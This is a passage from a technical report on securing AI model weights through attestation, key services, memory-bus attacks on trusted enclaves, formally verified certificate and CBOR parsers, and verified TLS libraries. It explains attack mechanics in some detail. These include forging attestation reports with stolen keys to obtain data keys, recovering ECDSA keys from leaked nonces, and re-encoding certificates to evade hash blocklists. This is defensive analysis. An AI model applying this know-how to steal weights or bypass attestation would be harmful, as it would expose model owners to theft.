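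How serious this is depends on how easily the private key can leak. The official description of the vulnerability in Cocos AI, another affected system, assumes that an attacker can first extract the key (SecuriTricks, *CVE-2026-33697*, 2026). *TEE Anchor* (2026) assumes that extracting it requires a physical attack if the protocol is otherwise robust. Sardar and colleagues reply that software flaws or poor random numbers could also expose the key, and cite a fault that made some AMD processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, accepts the findings but stresses that the flaw is in one way of building the protocol, not in attestation itself.

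Sardar and colleagues recommend checking the attestation report after the handshake and linking it to a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that attests that the server's temporary TLS key originated inside the protected machine, and holds back the client's data until this check succeeds.

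The KMS exchange is less exposed to relaying because KMS encrypts the data key to the public key in the attestation document. An attacker who forwards the document cannot decrypt the data key without the matching private key. However, KMS accepts the approved image on any AWS server unless the policy adds further limits. The policy can name the role that makes the request and require PCR3, which records the role of the parent server. These conditions make it harder for an attacker to run the image on their own server, where side-channel attacks are easier. AWS does not appear to have published a formal analysis of the whole exchange.

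### Attesting a server with GPUs

Nitro Enclaves have no GPU, so a large model cannot run in one at a useful speed. In September 2025, AWS introduced EC2 instance attestation, which measures a whole virtual server (AWS, 2025). The owner builds a disk image, called an Attestable AMI, and records its expected measurements. When the server starts, a virtual security chip called NitroTPM records what the server boots. The server can then send KMS a signed document, much as an enclave does.

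AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists servers with recent NVIDIA GPUs, including the P5, P6-B300 and P6e-GB200 types, and servers with Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Attestation of the GPU itself is a separate step.

For an ordinary boot, the key's policy checks PCR4 and PCR12, which cover the boot program and its command line. With Secure Boot, the policy can instead check PCR7, which identifies the certificates allowed to sign boot programs. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* warns that the policy will then accept old images until the owner changes the certificate, the same weakness as with PCR8.

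According to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, the measurements describe the server as it booted. If the image allows remote login, an administrator could log in after the loader has decrypted the weights and copy them without changing the measurements. The owner therefore has to build an image without such access, and AWS makes the customer responsible for configuring it.

A whole server also has a full operating system, GPU drivers and machine learning software, which add up to far more code than a small enclave contains. A flaw in any program that can read the weights could expose them, even if the image matches its measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of this larger attack surface when the entire virtual machine is the trusted execution environment. They also call attaching an ordinary accelerator to a protected CPU "not airtight", because the transfer between them is unencrypted.

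### Designs that load encrypted weights

The 2025 design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic uses the same exchange for the weights' data key, but does not specify where the key service runs. A cloud provider's KMS is the most convenient choice, because it can already check attestation documents. If the owner runs the service on a separate machine, an attacker who takes over the cloud account cannot change the key's policy, but the owner has to write the attestation check, protect the wrapping key and secure a connection over the internet. The third option, a key service inside the trusted execution environment, removes the outside connection.

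For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. A thief with valid permissions could then use the service only at those times.

The loader in this design can open many different models. It contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy of its image could find them. The model owner and the cloud provider can both audit its source code, but they also need to know that the running program came from that source. A reproducible build lets each of them compile the program and check that the results are identical. Tampering with only one party's build computer would then cause a mismatch.

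AWS engineers later demonstrated a similar design. In a talk summarised in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, they packaged a language model application, used envelope encryption and had KMS check the server's PCRs before releasing the key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a version in which the owner encrypts and signs the weights as part of a container image, a standard package for cloud software. The image stays unreadable until it reaches an attested environment. Both sources show how to combine these parts, but neither is evidence that a developer protects its most valuable weights this way in production.

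### Keys stolen through the memory bus

Everything so far assumes that only genuine hardware can sign an attestation report. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on Intel and AMD processors that undermine this assumption. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker inserts between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | Result |
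|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | about $50 | access to protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | under $1,000 | a stolen Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | stolen attestation keys, including from fully updated machines |

Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* explains that the first two attacks exploit deterministic memory encryption. TEE.fail does too. The processors use AES-XTS, so if a program writes the same 16 bytes to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the memory bus both times. An attacker can compare ciphertexts to work out some of the values without knowing the memory key.

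A few such values can be enough to recover a signing key. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer computes s from r, the message hash z, the private key d and a secret number k that it uses only once:

```
s = (z + r·d) / k        so        d = (s·k − z) / r
```

All calculations are modulo a large prime. Anyone can read r and s and compute z, so an attacker who learns k can calculate the private key from a single signature. For example, with 97 as the prime and z = 13, r = 5, s = 30 and k = 7, the second formula gives 197/5, which is 20 modulo 97. Secret-independent code does not prevent this attack, because it keeps secrets out of branches and addresses but can still write them to memory.

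TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine and, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, control of the operating system's kernel. A dishonest operator has both. The researchers used stolen keys to forge an Intel TDX report with nonsensical measurements. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts that the report passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the keys also let them run AI workloads without protection while passing NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

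A formally verified checker would have accepted the forged signature too. To steal weights, an attacker would put the approved measurements and his own public key into a report and sign it with a stolen key. The signature, certificates and measurements would all be valid, so the key service would encrypt the data key to his public key. He would need to attack only one machine whose reports the service accepts, even if it has never held the weights.

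Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Neither plans a fix, and Intel's memory encryption cannot be changed with a microcode update. Some customers may have expected more. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes NVIDIA as claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". It also quotes Anthropic as saying the enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". Nearly the same words appear in Anthropic's joint paper with Pattern Labs, in a list of what RAND requires for its two highest security levels, so the article may have mistaken a requirement for a claim about the enclave.

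Attackers do not always need physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that uses only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* says the attack lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge the servers' attestation reports.

The three physical attacks did not target the keys that sign Nitro attestation documents. AWS controls both those keys and the machines, so a customer has to trust one company completely. With Intel's SGX, Intel is responsible for the attestation keys while a cloud provider runs the machines.

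Key services can limit the damage by accepting reports only from particular machines. After the WhatsApp audit, Meta added controls on which processors its clients trust. *TEE Anchor* proposes that a trusted organisation vouch for each machine it owns and keeps physically secure. A key stolen from a processor the attacker bought would then be useless, because no trusted organisation has vouched for it, though an employee who can open an approved server could still steal that server's key.

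## Verified parsers for certificates and attestation reports

Before a key service can check the signature on an attestation report, it must extract the signature, the certificates and the public key from bytes that an attacker may have written. The parser, the code that extracts them, therefore runs before the service has any reason to trust the sender. If a malformed report makes the parser write outside a buffer, the attacker may be able to take over a service that can unwrap data keys. Callers of AWS KMS need AWS credentials, but an owner who runs a key service on the internet may have to parse reports from anybody.

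### A Nitro document, byte by byte

Nitro attestation documents use CBOR, a compact binary relative of the text format JSON, and COSE, a standard for signed CBOR messages. In CBOR, the first three bits of an item give its type. The other five hold a small number, or a code for how many of the next bytes hold a larger one. A Nitro document has this structure:

```
84               array of 4 items
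   44            item 1: byte string of 4 bytes, which contains
      A1             a map with 1 entry
      01             key 1, the signature algorithm
      38 22          value −35, ECDSA with SHA-384
   A0            item 2: empty map
   59 11 22      item 3: byte string of 4,386 bytes (measurements, public key, ...)
   58 60         item 4: byte string of 96 bytes (signature)
```

In CBOR, the hexadecimal bytes 38 22 encode −35. The first byte, 38, is 001 11000 in binary. Its first three bits give type 1, a negative number, and its last five give 24, which means that the next byte holds the value. That byte, 22, is 34 in decimal. CBOR represents the negative number −1 − x by storing x, so 34 represents −35.

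AMD's reports have a fixed layout instead. The measurement is always the 48 bytes starting at byte 144, so a parser only has to check the length and version and then copy the right bytes. Intel's reports have a fixed part followed by signature data of variable length. Each of the three companies links the signing key to its own root through X.509 certificates, which websites also use. Certificates use a third format, DER, in which each item has a type, a length and contents. For example, 02 01 05 is an integer, one byte long, with the value 5. Items can contain other items, so one wrong length can make a parser misread everything after it.

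### What a proof about a parser covers

EverParse generates parsers and the matching serialisers, which turn values back into bytes, from descriptions of message formats. Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2019), in *EverParse*, proved that the generated code is memory-safe and has two further properties. In simplified form:

```
inverse:            parse(serialise(v)) = v                for every value v
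unique encoding:    if parse(a) = parse(b), then a = b     for all valid inputs a and b
```

Researchers call the second property non-malleability. Together, the two properties guarantee that parsing a valid input b and serialising the result gives back b. If b parses to v, then serialise(v) also parses to v, so by non-malleability serialise(v) must equal b.

These properties do not guarantee that a parser interprets a value as the standard intends. Many certificates write years with two digits, where 00 to 49 stand for 2000 to 2049 and 50 to 99 for 1950 to 1999. If a parser adds 2000 to every two-digit year and its serialiser subtracts 2000, each still undoes the other and every year has one encoding, but a certificate that expired in 1999 looks valid until 2099. *ARMOR*, by Debnath, Jenkins and colleagues, reports that earlier researchers found mistakes in how the TLS libraries MatrixSSL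 and axTLS handled these dates.

### One certificate with two hashes

A certificate of 1,044 bytes begins with the four bytes in the first line below. The second line gives the same length in a longer form, which DER forbids:

```
30 82 04 10         sequence, length in the next 2 bytes: 1,040
30 83 00 04 10      sequence, length in the next 3 bytes: 1,040
```

The issuer's signature covers an inner part of the certificate, with the names, dates and public key, but not these opening bytes. Suppose an attacker has stolen a processor's attestation key, and a key service blocks the processor's certificate by its SHA-256 hash. The attacker replaces the first line with the second. A lenient parser reads the same certificate as before and the signature is still valid, but the new hash is not on the blocklist, so the service accepts reports signed with the stolen key. A parser proven to accept only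 one encoding of each certificate would reject the altered version.

Williams argues in *OpenSSL needs an ASN.1 compiler* that DER would have been unnecessary if programs had kept the signed bytes as received, because they could then check signatures without re-encoding the data. Keeping those bytes solves the problem for signatures, but in this example the signature check succeeded and the hash comparison failed.

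A blocklist of certificate hashes can be bypassed even when each certificate's encoding is unique. Anyone can turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid one, which changes the certificate's hash without breaking any rule of DER. A service should block the public key, or the issuer and serial number, instead of the hash.

### EverCBOR and signed messages

CBOR has the same weakness, since 39 00 22 also means −35. It also lets programs write a map's entries in any order. If a parser does not check for duplicate keys, a map could contain two values for PCR0, and two programs might read different ones. Deterministic CBOR, a stricter subset, requires sorted keys and the shortest form of every number. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that every value has only one encoding in this subset. The paper's library,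 EverCBOR, has about 6,000 lines of specification and 26,000 lines of implementation and proof. F* checks them in ten minutes on 24 processor cores, and KaRaMeL translates the implementation into C or Rust.

Nested data is a danger even to memory-safe parsers. The byte 81 starts an array with one item, so a message of a million such bytes describes arrays nested a million deep. A parser that calls itself for every level may run out of stack space and crash. EverCBOR instead counts the items it still expects. It starts at 1, subtracts 1 for each item it reads and adds the number of items inside. For the Nitro document above:

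| Item | Items still expected |
|---|---|
| start | 1 |
| array of 4 items | 1 − 1 + 4 = 4 |
| byte string with the algorithm | 3 |
| empty map | 2 |
| byte string with the contents | 1 |
| signature | 0 |

The message is complete when the count reaches zero. F* proves that this loop gives the right answer. Stack use is bounded because the code has no recursive functions, but the formal proof does not cover this bound.

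The team's second tool, EverCDDL, generates parsers and serialisers for particular messages from descriptions written in CDDL, a language for CBOR formats. Before generating code, it proves that the description allows only one reading of each message. The researchers found that the CDDL description in the COSE standard differed from the standard's text in two places. In one, it allowed a pair of header fields that the text forbids in the same message. The text is binding, so they corrected the description. A parser generated from the published version would not have enforced the rule, and no proof about the parser would have revealed the omission.

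They also built a verified program for signing and checking COSE messages. The checking function is proven to return contents only if they have a valid signature under the given public key. Checking a message with 896 bytes of contents took 58 microseconds with cryptography from HACL*, and parsing took only 2.4 microseconds. The generated code can be slower than unverified libraries on large data. Reading 100 MB of nested arrays took 4.9 seconds, compared with less than three for QCBOR and TinyCBOR. But an attestation document is only a few kilobytes long, so speed is no reason for a key service to avoid a verified parser.

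Compatibility is a bigger problem, because the COSE program handles only Ed25519 signatures, whereas AWS signs Nitro documents with ECDSA. Its parser also accepts only deterministic CBOR, which puts shorter field names first, but in published examples of Nitro documents `module_id` comes before `digest`. The parser would therefore probably accept the outer COSE message and reject the contents. To read today's documents, a verified parser would have to accept unsorted maps and still reject duplicate keys.

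C programs can call EverCBOR without proving anything themselves, but they must pass valid pointers and correct array lengths. Users must also trust the same tools as for HACL*, and the specifications that Ramananandro and colleagues wrote from their reading of the standards. Microsoft already uses formally verified parsers in its operating system and cloud, mostly for network packets with a simpler structure than CBOR.

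### ASN1* and DICE*

*ASN1★* (Ni, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2022) applies EverParse's specification method to DER, the encoding used in certificates, and proves that each value has a unique encoding. The tool produces OCaml, a language with automatic memory management, instead of the C that most cryptographic libraries use. It handles DER in general, so a certificate checker needs more code to interpret the parsed values.

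DICE* contains verified code that issues certificates. DICE is an industry standard for measured boot, in which a device hashes each program before starting it. The device then derives a new secret from the hash and the previous secret:

```
new secret = derive(old secret, hash of the next program)
```

If an attacker changes the program, the device derives a different secret and therefore different keys. The device issues certificates for the keys so that others can check which program it started. The developers proved functional correctness, memory safety and resistance to timing leaks, and also verified a library that writes the certificates in a limited form of X.509. In *DICE*, Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) report that the verified version has nearly the same code size and boot time as an existing unverified one.

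### ARMOR, from bytes to a chain of certificates

A certificate checker also has to decide whether to trust what it has parsed. It looks for a chain of certificates from a trusted root to the certificate in question, each certifying the next. ARMOR's proofs cover more of this process than ASN1*'s do. ARMOR is written in Agda, a language in which programs can include proofs of their own correctness, and its verification took twelve person-months.

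ARMOR describes the certificate format separately and proves that the parser accepts exactly the inputs that fit the description, rather than comparing the parser with a serialiser. It also proves that the chain-building code finds every chain that meets the definition and no others. ARMOR enforces 27 rules from the internet standard for certificates, including one that every certificate that issues another must carry a mark allowing it to do so. To know what the proofs establish, a reader has to trust about 5,700 lines of specifications.

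To test these specifications, Debnath and colleagues compared ARMOR with eleven other certificate libraries on two million real chains and two million synthetic ones. On the real chains, ARMOR agreed with each library at least 99.48 percent of the time. The disagreements and the synthetic chains revealed several faults:

| Fault | Libraries |
|---|---|
| accepts a serial number of zero | all except CERES |
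| fails to find an existing chain to a trusted root | Bouncy Castle, Sun's Java library, CERES |
| accepts random bytes as certificate policies, even when marked critical | OpenSSL, GnuTLS, WolfSSL |
| accepts extensions in certificates with a version number above 3 | OpenSSL, GnuTLS, Certvalidator |

The last fault in OpenSSL came from writing "at least 3" where the standard requires "exactly 3". The first fault stems partly from the standard, which requires a positive serial number in one sentence and a non-negative one in another. GnuTLS's developers fixed most of the faults reported to them, but most of the other developers declined to fix theirs because they saw no security risk.

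ARMOR also wrongly rejected five chains because its developers had misunderstood a rule about where to find lists of revoked certificates. The code correctly implemented the rule as they understood it, so only the comparison with other libraries exposed the mistake. Debnath and colleagues have since removed the incorrect rule.

*Chai* (2026) describes a newer system that uses AI agents to look for disagreements among 13 certificate libraries, including OpenSSL and BoringSSL. Such comparisons cannot find an error that every library shares. A verified checker can help with this kind of testing because its results come from an explicit specification that people can inspect.

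ARMOR took 2.6 seconds and about 1 GB of memory to accept a certificate chain, compared with 0.05 seconds and 7 MB for OpenSSL. A server that is about to load a terabyte of weights could wait 2.6 seconds for its key. The memory use is a greater risk, since an attacker might exhaust a key service's memory by sending it a few hundred chains at once. ARMOR also checks only RSA signatures, so it cannot validate the certificates of Nitro Enclaves, which use ECDSA.

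### Verdict and its replaceable rules

Verdict addresses ARMOR's speed and its strictness. Browsers deliberately deviate from the standard, and not all in the same way. When Chrome compares an issuer's name with the name in the next certificate, it ignores capital letters and extra spaces, whereas Firefox requires an exact match. Lin, McLoughlin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical, End-to-End Formally Verified X.509 Certificate Validators with Verdict*, therefore let users supply such rules as a policy, and proved one theorem that holds for any policy. It guarantees that Verdict accepts a certificate exactly when a valid path exists. In simplified form:

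```
there is a path c₁, c₂, ..., cₙ such that
    c₁ is the certificate in question and cₙ is a trusted root
    cᵢ₊₁ issued cᵢ, according to the signature and the policy
    no certificate appears twice
    the policy accepts the whole path
```

The phrase "there is" matters because several paths may exist. Early versions of OpenSSL and GnuTLS did not try them all, which caused a large outage in 2020 when clients rejected server certificates that had another valid path.

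ARMOR has separate proofs for its stages but no single theorem that combines them, and an unverified Python program connects the stages. Verdict's theorem covers parsing, path building and the policy rules together. Users must still trust the policy itself, the proof tool, the Rust compiler and the glue code that calls EverCrypt or AWS-LC to check signatures.

Verdict's parser uses Vest, a library for building verified parsers in Rust. Vest suits certificates, but Ramananandro and colleagues found in a 2025 comparison with their own work that it could not handle formats with unlimited nesting, such as CBOR. A Nitro checker would therefore have needed another parser for the CBOR document that contains the certificates.

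Lin and colleagues wrote Verdict versions of the certificate policies in Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSL and tested them on more than ten million certificates. Verdict was about as fast as the originals and added negligible delay to the TLS library Rustls. A model owner could in principle write a policy for the certificates that AWS, AMD or Intel issues to its own hardware.

### Questions that a parser cannot answer

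A parser extracts a report's contents for the key service. Deciding whether the service should release a key is a separate problem, and ARMOR solves only part of it.

| Question | ARMOR |
|---|---|
| Does the chain lead to a trusted root? | yes, with proofs |
| Are the certificates in date, and may the issuers issue them? | yes, with proofs |
| Do the names in neighbouring certificates match? | yes, but the code that normalises the spelling has no proofs |
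| Are the signatures valid? | yes, in Python, with some verified routines |
| Has an issuer revoked a certificate? | no |
| Does the certificate belong to the expected server? | no |
| Is the processor's firmware recent enough? | no |
| Are the measurements the approved ones? | no |

The last two questions concern the report and not its certificates, so they need a specification of their own. Firmware rules are easy to get wrong because a report lists versions for several components. Suppose that the owner sets minimum versions for two of them:

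| | Microcode | Boot firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 115 | 3 |
| Report | 116 | 2 |

The parser extracts both numbers correctly. But if a programmer then compares the rows as the decimal numbers 115.3 and 116.2, the report passes with outdated boot firmware. An attacker could exploit this mistake by running old firmware with a known flaw and updating only the microcode. The specification therefore has to require that each component reach its own minimum.

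Meta's missing freshness check and the relay attacks on attested TLS were also failures of judgement, because in both cases the attacker used a genuine report that any correct parser would have accepted.

### The checkers in use

Intel's library for verifying attestation reports is in C++, and AWS's enclave SDK is in C. The Confidential Containers project, which runs cloud containers inside trusted execution environments, uses Rust for its attestation service, Trustee. Mishandling a length field can cause a memory error in C or C++. Safe Rust stops the program instead, so an attacker may still be able to crash the service.

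The developers of the verified parsers have published trials with other kinds of software. Debnath and colleagues connected ARMOR to BoringSSL and used it to visit websites, Lin and colleagues tested their parser with Rustls, and Ramananandro and colleagues tested theirs on COSE signing and a secure boot protocol. An owner can find out whether a particular attestation checker uses a verified parser by looking for EverParse, Vest or Verdict in its list of dependencies.

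The benefit would be greatest for memory safety. AWS, AMD and Intel issue the certificates for their own attestation keys, so an attacker would have to get one of them to sign an odd certificate before exploiting a lenient rule about version numbers. A memory error is much easier to exploit because the checker parses the certificates before it can verify any signature, so the attacker doesn't need a signed one.

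The owner must decide how to handle revoked certificates. The *Solidity AWS Nitro Attestation validator*, which checks Nitro documents on a blockchain, does not support revocation. According to its documentation, AWS's own instructions for verifying these documents disable revocation checks. A checker proven to follow those instructions would therefore accept revoked certificates unless the owner adds a separate blocklist.

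## Sending weights over a network: verified parts of TLS

Checking a certificate is one step of TLS 1.3, the protocol a server normally uses to download encrypted weights and request their data key. Researchers have proved a good deal about the protocol's design, but widely used TLS libraries have proofs for only some of their code.

### Fetching a file with TLS 1.3

Suppose a loader downloads the encrypted base-2 from a storage server.

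1. The loader sends a fresh public key and a list of the algorithms it supports.
2. The storage server replies with a fresh public key of its own. Both sides compute the same secret, and a procedure called the key schedule turns it into several keys. From here on, both sides encrypt their messages.
3. The storage server sends its certificate, a signature over all the messages so far, and an HMAC tag over the same messages.
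4. The loader checks the certificate, the signature and the tag, and sends a tag of its own.
5. The storage server cuts the file into records of up to 16,384 bytes and encrypts each one, usually with AES-GCM.

If the loader skipped the certificate check in step 4, an attacker on the network could answer with his own certificate, and everything else would work normally. The signature covers the earlier messages so that an attacker cannot remove the strongest algorithms from the loader's list in step 1 undetected.

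For each direction, the key schedule supplies a key and a 12-byte starting value, the IV. Both sides number the records from zero and compute each nonce as the exclusive-or of the IV and the record's number. If the IV ends in 1E, the nonces end as follows:

```
record 0:   1E ⊕ 00 = 1E
record 1:   1E ⊕ 01 = 1F
record 2:   1E ⊕ 02 = 1C
```

Different record sequence numbers always give different nonces. The sender doesn't transmit the sequence number, so if an attacker drops or swaps records, the receiver uses the wrong nonce and the tag check fails.

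A 1 TB file fills about 61 million records. The TLS standard advises changing keys after about 24 million full-size AES-GCM records, so a single connection would need at least two key updates. Each update installs a new key and IV and resets the record number to zero.

### Proofs about the design

TLS 1.3 went through 28 drafts, and researchers analysed it while its designers were still changing it. According to *It Takes a Village* (2025), this work strongly influenced the final version. For draft 18, researchers produced both a ProVerif analysis, which assumes the cryptography is perfect, and the first machine-checked cryptographic proof of the protocol.

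Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Takes on TLS 1.3* (September 2026) reported on 19 security questions that the company's own tool had checked against an active attacker. The tool found no attack for 16 of them and produced the three counterexamples that the company had predicted. Each participant could run at most two sessions at once, so the result does not rule out attacks that need more.

All these proofs are about models of the protocol, and only proofs about the code can exclude programming mistakes. In the Heartbleed bug, for example, a missing length check in OpenSSL let attackers read a server's memory. Some TLS libraries have also accepted handshake messages in the wrong order, which let attackers bypass the protocol's guarantees.

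### miTLS and Project Everest

In 2013, researchers published miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS 1.2 that covered the handshake (steps 1 to 4) and the record layer (step 5). They wrote it in a functional programming language, and nobody considered it practical, according to *High Assurance Cryptographic Software using Rust and Rocq* (Hansen, 2025).

Project Everest, which also produced HACL* and EverCrypt, set out to verify TLS 1.3. Its researchers verified a record layer in F* and proved that the encrypted stream is secure if the underlying ciphers are. They never completed the proof of the handshake, so the record layer received its keys from code that was not fully verified.

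Everest's researchers also built a record layer for QUIC, a newer transport protocol that uses the TLS 1.3 handshake but encrypts its own packets. QUIC packets can arrive out of order, so each must carry part of its packet number, which QUIC encrypts to make connections harder to track. The researchers used EverCrypt's ciphers and proved the record layer memory-safe, correct and secure. It handled nearly 2 GB per second, enough to move a 1 TB file in under nine minutes. Neither of Everest's record layers appears to be in production software.

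F*'s *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server* describes a later attempt to verify the handshake, this time with AI agents. The agents took about two weeks and $3,000 of GPT-5.5 usage to write a first version. The implementation and its proofs exceed 130,000 lines, from which F*'s tools generate 45,000 lines of C. People need to trust a specification of a few thousand lines, which agents also wrote, but they don't have to review the implementation.

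To test this specification, the agents proved that a client and server that have seen the same handshake messages derive the same keys. The proof does not cover an attacker who changes the messages or tries to learn the keys, and the F* verification does not establish cryptographic security. The program can connect to OpenSSL as both client and server. It relies on OpenSSL to validate certificates, and its developers do not consider it ready for production.

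### s2n-tls at Amazon

AWS took on a smaller verification project with s2n-tls, a TLS library in C that it released in 2015 and uses in production, including for its S3 storage service. Galois' *Proving Amazon’s s2n correct* describes proofs of two components, HMAC and the generator that supplies random bits. For HMAC, the engineers linked 103 lines of C to a three-line Cryptol specification. The proofs run again whenever a programmer changes the code. TLS 1.3 uses HMAC to derive keys and to compute the tags in steps 3 and 4.

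In 2018, AWS and Galois added a proof that the handshake's C code moves from message to message in an order that a Cryptol model of the standard permits. The proof does not cover the parsing of those messages or the secrecy of the keys.

The timing proofs from AWS's SideTrail tool cover an older method of encrypting records, in which the time taken to reject a record could reveal part of the plaintext. s2n-tls does extra work to even out these times, and SideTrail checks that the remaining difference stays below a fixed limit. TLS 1.3 dropped this method, so the proofs do not apply to a TLS 1.3 download.

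When a loader fetches weights from S3, only Amazon's end of the connection runs s2n-tls. A Python loader's end usually runs OpenSSL.

### Bertie, checked with three tools

Bertie is a TLS 1.3 implementation in Rust. Bhargavan began it in 2021 and later brought it to Cryspen, which develops libcrux. In Bhargavan, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Security and Functional Verification of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations in Rust*, it appears under the name Bert13. The team translated the Rust code with hax and used a different tool for each kind of property:

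| Tool | Rust code | Translated code | What the proofs establish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSProve | 425 lines | 815 lines | keys from the key schedule look random to an attacker | 11 min 17 s |
| ProVerif | 1,723 lines | 5,980 lines | the server is genuine, and past sessions stay secret | 20 s |
| F* | 3,264 lines | 10,964 lines | the code doesn't crash, and messages have only one reading | 1 min 21 s |

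The ProVerif analysis allows any number of sessions. It shows that when a client completes a handshake, the named server has completed it too and holds the same keys, unless an attacker has stolen the server's private key. If the private key is stolen after a session ends, that session's keys remain secret.

The ProVerif analysis depends on a receiver being able to recover exactly the values that the sender put into a message. The team used F* to prove this for Bertie's real message formats. F* also exposed a bug in an earlier version that would have let an opening message of fewer than 34 bytes crash the server. But no formal proof connects the results from the three tools, and only the main one of the six lemmas in the key schedule proof is machine-checked. The team derives the other five from the correctness of libcrux.

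Hansen presents Bertie as software for real use. It completes a handshake with post-quantum protection in about 6 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 3 and works with Chrome and Firefox. In an earlier package description, Cryspen (2023) said it was not yet ready for public use, and no large production deployment appears to exist.

### Rejected signatures and unchecked certificates

Symbolic Software's *CE Labs’ Approach to TLS* (March 2026), first published as *Cryspen's Approach to TLS*, reported four defects in Cryspen's TLS code. Two are in Bertie and two are in rustls-libcrux, which connects libcrux to rustls, a widely used TLS library in Rust.

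One defect in rustls-libcrux concerns ECDSA signatures on P-256, which consist of two 32-byte numbers. DER, the format for certificates, also allows negative numbers, so it puts a zero byte in front of any positive number whose first bit is 1:

```
first byte 5A = 0101 1010     DER stores  5A ...        32 bytes
first byte C3 = 1100 0011     DER stores  00 C3 ...     33 bytes
```

rustls-libcrux rejected numbers with 33 bytes. Each of the two numbers has the extra byte about half the time, so the code accepted only about one valid signature in four. Symbolic Software concludes that TLS 1.3 connections fail 75 percent of the time, but this applies only to servers that sign with P-256. A second attempt may succeed because the server makes a new signature for each handshake.

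With TLS 1.2, rustls-libcrux encrypted each record and then discarded the authentication tag. The other side rejects a record without a tag, so the connection fails. Both defects prevent a loader from getting its file, but neither exposes the contents to an attacker. A routine test against an ordinary server would probably have revealed them.

Bertie's missing certificate check is more dangerous. The client reads the public key from the server's certificate and uses it to verify the signature in step 3, but does not check who issued the certificate, which server it names or whether it has expired. An attacker can therefore make a certificate for any server name and sign with his own key.

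Hansen states that Bertie leaves these checks to the program that uses it and treats its own certificate module as untrusted. The proof that the server is genuine can hold only for programs that do the checks. A programmer who reads that Bertie's server authentication is verified could easily leave them out.

The last defect lets an attacker crash a Bertie client or server with a single malformed public key. The F* proof that the code cannot crash did not rule this out, probably because it relied on the assumption that the functions in Bertie's wrapper around libcrux were safe. The faulty lines are in that wrapper, which is not on the list of parts that the team translated for the proof.

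Bhargavan replied to Symbolic Software's earlier articles in February, before it published these findings. Neither he nor Cryspen appears to have responded to the findings or announced fixes. In June, Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering into a spin-off and now concentrates on verification tools (*Announcing CE Labs*, 2026).

### rustls on AWS-LC

A loader in Rust is more likely to use rustls with AWS-LC, its default cryptography library since 2024. AWS-LC performs the cryptographic computations, while rustls runs the handshake, numbers the records and decides when to change keys. Rust protects rustls against memory errors, but rustls has no machine-checked proofs for these tasks.

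AWS's proofs cover point multiplication for Curve25519, but its AES-GCM proof applies only to calls that have no additional data and whose input is a whole number of 16-byte blocks. TLS 1.3 passes a 5-byte header as additional data with every record. It also adds a byte for the record's type, which makes a full record 16,385 bytes long, one byte more than a whole number of blocks. The proof therefore covers none of the roughly 61 million records in a 1 TB download.

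Even a complete proof of AES-GCM would depend on rustls supplying the right key and nonce. Suppose a TLS library reset the record number to zero during a key update but kept the old key and IV. The next record would reuse the nonce of the connection's first record. The receiver would reject the new record because it had already switched to the new key, but an eavesdropper would have both ciphertexts.

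### When the file is already encrypted

If the eavesdropper's two records both came from the encrypted file, she would learn only the exclusive-or of two pieces of ciphertext. Someone who breaks TLS completely still needs the data key to read the weights. If the loader checks the file's own tags, key commitment and encryption context, an attacker cannot make it accept altered weights or a different model, and can at worst interrupt the download.

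TLS matters more for the loader's other traffic. Unless the loader uses attestation, the key service returns the data key in plaintext inside the TLS session, so anyone who breaks that session can decrypt every copy of the file. With attestation, TLS doesn't have to hide the data key, but the loader still needs TLS to know that the reply is genuine.

Credentials need protection too. AWS requests carry only a signature, but many other services accept an access token, which works for whoever presents it. Storage services can also issue temporary download links that work for anyone who has them. TLS hides these tokens and links from the network, though an observer can still estimate the file's size and see when the download happened.

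### Moving weights between accelerator servers

Large models often run on several servers connected by a much faster network than the one that delivered the file. These servers commonly use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards copy data directly from one machine's memory to another's without involving their processors. TLS normally runs as software on the processor, so it does not protect these copies. InfiniBand, a common network for RDMA, checks access keys, but those keys travel in plaintext.

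A 400-gigabit-per-second link carries 50 GB per second, and one core running EverCrypt's AES-GCM encrypts about 3.6 GB per second. To encrypt this traffic in software, each end would need 14 cores per link, or more than 110 cores for a server with eight links.

Owners can avoid the problem when loading a model by sending each server the encrypted file, or just the part it needs, and releasing the data key to each server separately. The fast network then carries only ciphertext, which each server decrypts inside its trusted execution environment.

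During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no already encrypted file of the new values to send. Servers that each hold part of a model may exchange weights continually, and in reinforcement learning the training servers regularly send updated weights to the servers that generate text. An owner who doesn't trust the network between them has to encrypt the traffic, which some network cards can do in hardware. With IPsec, one card encrypts and the card at the destination decrypts. MACsec normally protects only the link to the next device, so every switch along the way handles the weights in plaintext. The cards' makers do not appear to have published machine-checked proofs for the chips, firmware and drivers that perform the encryption.

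## The encrypted channel between CPU and GPU

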